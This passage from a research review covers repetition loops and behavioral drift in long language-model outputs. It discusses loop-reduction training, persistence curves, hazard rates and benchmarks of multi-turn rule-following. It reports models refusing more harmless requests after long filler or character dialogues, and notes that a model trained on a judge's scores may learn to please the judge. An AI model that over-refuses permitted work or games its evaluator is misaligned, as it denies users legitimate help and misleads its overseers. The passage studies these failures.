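The edit did not work well on new prompts. In 96 further answers, it removed five loops but created three, so the total fell only from 6 to 4. Edits to two neurons in E2B, three in E4B and 1,062 in the 31-billion-parameter model worked better. The 26-billion-parameter model sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks, and the chosen edit there switched off three of them. Across all four models, loops on new prompts fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers, although in the 26-billion-parameter model the chosen edit did no better than random ones.

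Most of these answers had a limit of 1,536 tokens. When Lazaridis and colleagues gave the two largest models 4,000 or 8,000 tokens for the hardest lists, many answers stopped repeating but still did not end. The table covers 48 answers per row.

| Model | Repeated until the limit | Kept correcting itself until the limit | Ended on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
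| 31B, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

The edits roughly halved the repetition, but even fewer answers ended. In one answer, the 31-billion-parameter model spent thousands of tokens on the title of one television episode. It wrote "I am looping" and said it would list the titles correctly, then returned to the same question. Lazaridis and colleagues think that such models lack the fact they are searching for, and removing the repetition can't supply it. Their experiments don't establish this as the cause.

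Antidoom had a similar but better result. Of the 181 Qwen answers that had looped before training, 68 ended on their own after training, while the other 113 still ran to the limit of 4,000 tokens. Some of those 113 may have been making progress and needed more room. Across all 400 prompts, the number of answers that ended on their own rose from 95 to 189.

### Does the training restore the ability to finish?

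Loops most clearly disrupt a model's trained disposition to reach an answer and end its turn. Antidoom's training examples contain no correct answers and do not teach the model when to stop. If a model finishes more often after this training, it must have kept much of that disposition, which loops had been blocking. The 94 additional Qwen answers that ended on their own support this conclusion, as do the higher scores Liquid AI reports.

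Other loops seem to occur because the model has no good next step. The edited Gemma models fit this description, and so do the reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues studied, which still wrote overly long answers at temperatures where they rarely looped. Preventing exact repetition in these cases removes only a symptom, because the model lacks knowledge or skill that more training against loops is unlikely to provide.

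Antidoom may reduce looping without removing the mechanism that sustains a loop. In the analysis by Lee and colleagues, the risk of a long loop depends on how likely the model is to enter a loop and how likely it is to stay in it. Antidoom trains the model only on the start of a loop, whereas DITTO trains it on text that is already repetitive. After Antidoom training, a model may be as likely as before to stay in a loop if it enters one, or if a user's message contains many copies of a sentence. Liquid AI could check this by feeding the trained model repeated sentences, as Xu and colleagues did, and measuring whether each copy still makes the next more likely.

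## Measuring and training behavior that lasts

A loop rate, such as those Liquid AI reports before and after Antidoom, gives one number for a whole answer. It does not show when a model's behavior fails, or whether anything besides variety has failed. A persistence curve would show both. Researchers would choose a trained disposition, test it at fixed points in a long output or conversation, and plot the share of runs in which it still holds.

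The disposition has to be specific. Ko and Geiping cite an argument that post-training never coherently defines the assistant character, so two researchers could disagree about whether a model "still behaves like the assistant". They are more likely to agree on whether it refuses 50 listed harmful requests and answers 50 listed harmless ones.

### From a failure rate to a curve

If a model has a fixed chance $h$ of failing in each stretch of 1,000 tokens, the share of runs without a failure after $n$ stretches is $(1-h)^n$.

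With $h=0.01$ and $n=50$, $(1-h)^n = 0.99^{50}\approx0.605$, so about 60 percent of runs are intact after 50,000 tokens. Sinha and colleagues summarize such a curve by its horizon length, the point where the success rate falls below a chosen level, usually one half. If the failure rate is constant, the success rate reaches one half at $n=\ln 0.5/\ln(1-h)$.

| Failure rate per 1,000 tokens | Intact after 10,000 tokens | After 50,000 | After 100,000 | Half have failed by |
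|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693,000 tokens |
| 1% | 90% | 60% | 37% | 69,000 tokens |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% | 34,000 tokens |

This curve counts first failures, so it can only fall. A curve of the share of runs that pass at each point can also rise, because a model may fail one test and pass the next. A large gap between the two curves means that models often recover after a failure.

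The number of runs limits what a curve can show. If 121 of 200 runs are intact at some point, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 54 to 67 percent. If none of the 200 runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as the $q$ that solves

$$(1-q)^{200}=0.05$$

which is about 1.5 percent per run. In a million runs of the same kind, that would be 15,000 failures. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Testing each run at ten points does not turn 200 runs into 2,000 independent observations, so *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* estimates its uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

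Random samples are also a poor way to study rare situations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.01 percent of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 200 messages would have only a 2 percent chance of including one such message. Deliberately difficult tests like OpenAI's avoid this problem, but the company warns that error rates on these tests do not describe average use.

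### Rising risk and runs that end early

The share of runs that have not failed falls as generation continues, even if the disposition never weakens, because each step carries the same risk of failure. To find out whether the risk rises, researchers need to measure the hazard, which is the chance of failing at a given step among runs that have not failed yet.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* measured hazards for Qwen3-8B on a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, the model had to write a running count, process a new record and say whether the record's code had appeared before. It made no counting errors across 20 runs, a total of 8,000 steps. On the check for repeated codes, the hazard rose from 0.19 percent per step in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second.

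But the test also became harder. Codes that recurred after 150 or 300 steps could only appear late, and many of the misses were on these codes. For codes that recurred after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. In the second half it also wrongly reported more new codes as repeats, perhaps because it had more old codes to confuse them with. A persistence test therefore needs questions of equal difficulty at every position.

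The hazard can also be highest at the start. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. Agents built on eight models faced this choice at up to 20 steps per run, in 84,540 runs. They gave in during 17.6 percent of all runs, including 6.2 percent in which they did so at the start. If the hazard were constant, it would have to be only about 1 percent per step to produce the same total.

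A falling hazard can come from mixing different models or prompts. If half of the runs fail quickly and the other half almost never fail, the combined hazard drops once the fragile runs have failed, even though no run has become more reliable. Researchers should therefore plot the hazard separately for each model and type of task.

Another problem is that many runs end before they fail. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail in the first 10,000 tokens, 30 then finish their task, and 6 of the remaining 60 fail in the next 10,000. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Bogdanov and colleagues used, multiplies the success rates among the runs still under observation:

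$$\left(1-\frac{10}{100}\right)\left(1-\frac{6}{60}\right)=0.81$$

Counting the 30 finished runs as successes throughout would give 84 percent. The method assumes those runs would have failed at the same rate as the others if they had continued. This assumption is doubtful when hard problems lead to both longer answers and more failures.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) tested conversations under sustained adversarial pressure. The quarter of conversations with the most accumulated drift stayed consistent for a median of 4.2 rounds. More than half of the low-risk conversations were still consistent near the end of the test, at about eight rounds, so their median is at least 7.8.

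### What each measure misses

No single measure covers loops, drift and a return to base-model behavior.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Loop detector | Where exact repetition begins | Reworded repetition and drift without a loop |
| Compression ratio | How repetitive a whole transcript is | When the repetition began, and whether the task required it |
| Behavioral probe | Whether a disposition still governs an answer | Behavior between probes |
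| Activation projection | How assistant-like the hidden states are at each token | Whether the answer is harmful, since one persona can be safer than another at the same position |
| Gap between base and tuned model | Where post-training still changes predictions | Dispositions that the current text gives no occasion to use |

Loop detectors and compression need only the text, so they take little enough compute to run on every output. Activation projections and the base-model comparison require access to the network, and the comparison also requires the base model. Xiang's comparison of hidden states after two different prompts measures the influence of an instruction rather than a trained disposition.

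Behavioral probes come closest to measuring what users care about, but they should stay out of the conversation, as in Ding and colleagues' tests on coding sessions. *SPASM* (2026), a system for simulating dialogues, puts its persona questions to the model in a separate call before every turn and compares the meaning of each answer with that of the model's original answer. Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated each long dialogue once, cut it at ten points, and added the same test questions at each cut. They also generated each dialogue again with the user's questions reordered, so that the results would not depend on one sequence of topics.

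Even in a separate copy, the probe is a new message that can pull the model back to its usual character. A model that passes still has the disposition available but may not have been following it in the preceding text, so researchers should also score the main output.

The scoring also has gaps. *PICon* (2026) notes that most judges of persona consistency look for contradictions within a conversation. They don't check whether the persona's claims fit real-world facts, or whether the model gives the same answer when someone repeats a question. Expert judgment varies too. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with each other in only 71 to 77 percent of cases.

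### Separating length from repetition

When a model fails inside a long loop, the cause could be the length of the context or the repetition in it. An experiment could separate the two by giving the model the same test request after four kinds of context. The percentages below are invented.

| Context before the request | Length | Disposition holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 500 tokens | 98% |
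| Ordinary text | 20,000 tokens | 93% |
| Forced repetition | 500 tokens | 90% |
| Forced repetition | 20,000 tokens | 60% |

Here length alone lowers the score by 5 points and repetition alone lowers it by 8. Together they lower it by 38, so 25 points of the drop come from combining them. The experiment should test repeated sentences and repeated single tokens separately, because self-reinforcement stabilizes sentence loops, while long runs of one token can end in divergence. Running the base model on the same four contexts would show whether a failing assistant answers the way the base model does.

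The second stage tests recovery. After each context, the user makes a normal request, such as asking for a short recipe, and then repeats the test request. If the disposition returns, the context suppressed it only temporarily. If it returns only in a new conversation, without the old text, that text was still suppressing it.

The full design is a proposal, but two studies have tested parts of it. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to harmful and harmless tasks for AI agents. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5 to 40 percent. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent, so the extra refusals may reflect confusion rather than caution. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80 percent of harmful tasks without filler and far fewer with 200,000 tokens. The paper gives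 the lower rate as 10 percent in one place and half the original rate in another. At 200,000 tokens, Grok's score on harmless tasks had dropped to zero.

The kind of filler also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano did best with coherent text, worse with random tokens, and worst with descriptions of other tasks. Filler between the task and the answer reduced performance more than filler before the task. A study of length should therefore use several kinds of ordinary text and keep the instruction in the same place.

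*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* also tested recovery. The running count failed in all 20 runs when the researcher inserted irrelevant text before each record, and in none without it. Errors in processing the current record hardly changed. In another experiment, the researcher added 10 to the count in one of the model's answers, and the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When each later message stated the correct count, the model returned to it in all 20, usually within one step. A count is not a trained disposition, but the result shows why a recovery test matters. The model could still count correctly, and continued from a wrong number only because it was in its context.

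### Benchmarks of long interactions

Several recent benchmarks suggest that forgetting is not the main reason models stop following instructions. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then continued the conversation without mentioning it. They tested the rule after 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12 turns, with 125 tests per model. A response passed only if it followed the rule and did what the user had just asked. For every failure, they asked the model to state the rule in a separate copy of the conversation.

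| Model | Passed at turn 3 | Passed at turn 12 | Failures in 125 tests | Failures where the model could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92% | 96% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 92% | 96% | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 96% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 88% | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 54% | 47 | 43 |

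The models could state the rule in 70 of 79 failures, or 88.6 percent. The average pass rate barely changed, from 90.9 percent at turn 3 to 90.0 percent at turn 12. With 25 tests per model at each depth, each answer is worth 4 points, so most of the changes in the table amount to one answer, and even Gemini's 10-point drop amounts to only two or three answers.

Zhu and Yuan also tested the six other models on numerical, formatting and logical rules later in the conversation. They passed 94.4 percent of tests at turn 12, 95.8 percent at turn 30 and 90.3 percent at turn 50. At turn 50, the models could state every numerical rule but followed only 79.2 percent of them. All five failures involved counting something in the answer. A model might make the same counting mistakes in its first reply, so giving it the same request without the long conversation would be a useful control.

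Pressure can matter more than the number of turns. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) had models develop an idea under fixed constraints over several turns, with either neutral or pressuring prompts. Under pressure, the share of Gemini Flash-Lite runs that broke the constraints while still recalling them jumped from 42.1 percent at turn 1 to 78.9 percent at turn 2, then rose only to 86.8 percent by turn 5. GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21.1 percent. Measuring only at the first and last turns would have made Flash-Lite's sudden increase look gradual.

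*One Battle After Another* (2025) measures endurance, which is how many turns a model can keep following a changing set of instructions. Without a system prompt explaining the task, Gemini 3 Pro lasted nearly 5 fewer turns, but Llama 4 followed instructions slightly better. Endurance results therefore depend partly on how the tester sets up the conversation.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues used much longer dialogues, of up to 110,000 tokens. Accuracy on a test of precise formatting instructions declined steadily when the earlier dialogue consisted of practical tasks, but only fluctuated when it was about the model's assigned character. Models playing a character came to refuse more harmful requests, but in the dialogues about the character they also refused more harmless ones, such as a question about how to stage a massacre for a TV show. Testing only harmful requests would have made the change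 look like a pure gain in safety.

### Training on long conversations

Short training examples contain few of the failures that matter in long use. At a failure rate of 1 percent per 1,000 tokens, only 2 percent of 2,000-token outputs include a failure, compared with about 40 percent of 50,000-token outputs. Training on long outputs provides more failures to correct, but generating them takes far more compute.

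One approach is to reward consistency at every turn. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play human users: a patient, a student and a conversation partner. Without this training, simulated patients with depression often became cheerful after a few turns. During training, the model wrote whole dialogues, and a judge model scored each reply $r_i$ as 1 if it fit the description $P$ of the persona and 0 if it did not. The consistency of a dialogue with $T$ replies is the average score:

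$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}J(P,r_i)$$

Compared with the original model, consistency rose by 58.5 percent in open conversation, 37.6 percent in the mental health dialogues and 20.6 percent in the teaching dialogues. Supervised fine-tuning and a form of preference training achieved less. The improvement also lasted in tests of longer dialogues, up to 60 turns.

Training the model on dialogues it had generated reduces exposure bias, because the training data includes the model's own mistakes. However, Abdulhai and colleagues used the same kind of score for training and for the main test, so the model may partly have learned to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Human ratings also showed an improvement, but they covered only ten dialogues.

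Supervised fine-tuning can help too. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated public meetings and measured how recognizable each speaker remained. The average change between early and late turns was 0.128 for models given only a prompt and 0.080 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced the change in 12 of 18 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and fine-tuning had no effect, a result at least that good would occur about 12 percent of the time. In the fine-tuned models, speakers often became more recognizable over time, probably because the transcript looked more like the training examples as it grew.

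*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) trains the hidden state directly. At each turn of a simulated dialogue, it compares the model's internal representation of the persona with one answer that fits the persona and several that don't. If $s(r)$ is the similarity to answer $r$, divided by a constant that controls how sharply the method separates the answers, the loss is

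$$-\ln\frac{\exp(s(r_{\text{correct}}))}{\sum_r \exp(s(r))}$$

The loss is about 0.17 when the correct answer scores 8 and two wrong ones score 6 and 5. If the persona drifts and all three scores become equal, the loss rises to 1.10. Training therefore pushes the representation back toward the persona at every turn.

These methods concern characters that a prompt describes. The most relevant evidence on the assistant's own dispositions is OpenAI's July 2026 result from training a model to remember its instructions. OpenAI also reported that improving the model's performance on tests it had built from real failures made the model safer in later use. It published no numbers for either result.

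### Practicing recovery

Training can also start from a context that has already gone wrong. Qi and colleagues showed that this can work for refusals by training a model on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. This made the model less likely to continue a harmful answer once it had begun.

A similar method for loops is only a proposal. Developers could take an output that has started to loop, cut it after several copies, and add a continuation that ends the loop and returns to the task. The training loss should cover only the new continuation. If it also covered the copies, the model would learn to write them, and Pipis and colleagues found that even one looping example in a thousand can strengthen loops. These examples would teach the model to leave a loop, which Antidoom does not do because it trains only on the start of one.

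The same idea could apply to drift. Developers would let a model write or converse for a long time, stop it at random points, add a test request, and reward the answer they would want in a new conversation. The points should be random because a model could otherwise learn to behave well only at the points where tests usually appear. Some requests should be harmless, so that the model isn't rewarded for refusing everything. To see whether the training generalizes, researchers would need to test the model at lengths and on topics absent from training.

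### When the model should change

A model that never changed its behavior would have a perfect persistence curve, even if it ignored users who had good reason to change its role. For example, a user who first wanted a strict examiner may later want a patient tutor. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalize justified changes. A convincing simulated patient might gradually feel better, though it should not recover in two turns.

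Zhu and Yuan measured this drawback in a method that records the active rule, restates it before each answer, and checks the answer against it. The method raised compliance by up to 24.4 points when the rule stayed the same. But when the user had replaced the rule and the record was out of date, models still enforced the old rule in 26 of 35 cases (74.3 percent). They never did so when the record was updated. Recognizing when a rule has changed is therefore harder than making models persistent.

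Liao (2025), in *Overcoming State Inertia*, addresses the opposite failure, in which a model clings to outdated information. If a user who once said they loved spicy food now has a stomach ache, the model should not recommend a curry. Liao trains models to prefer answers that fit the latest messages over answers that fit old ones, and also lowers the attention scores of earlier turns. The score of a message from $\Delta$ turns ago changes by

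$$-0.5\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

which multiplies its weight, before rescaling, by 0.61 after 8 turns and 0.37 after 16. The system prompt is exempt, so the developer's rules keep their full weight. An instruction that the user gave in the first turn has no such protection, even if the user still wants the model to follow it.

A persistence test therefore needs a second curve showing how often the model adopts legitimate changes to its instructions from the user or developer. It should also include changes the model ought to reject, such as a user's claim that the safety rules no longer apply. Ordinary conversations need checking too. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT notes about safety risks from earlier conversations, it found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes in everyday chats.
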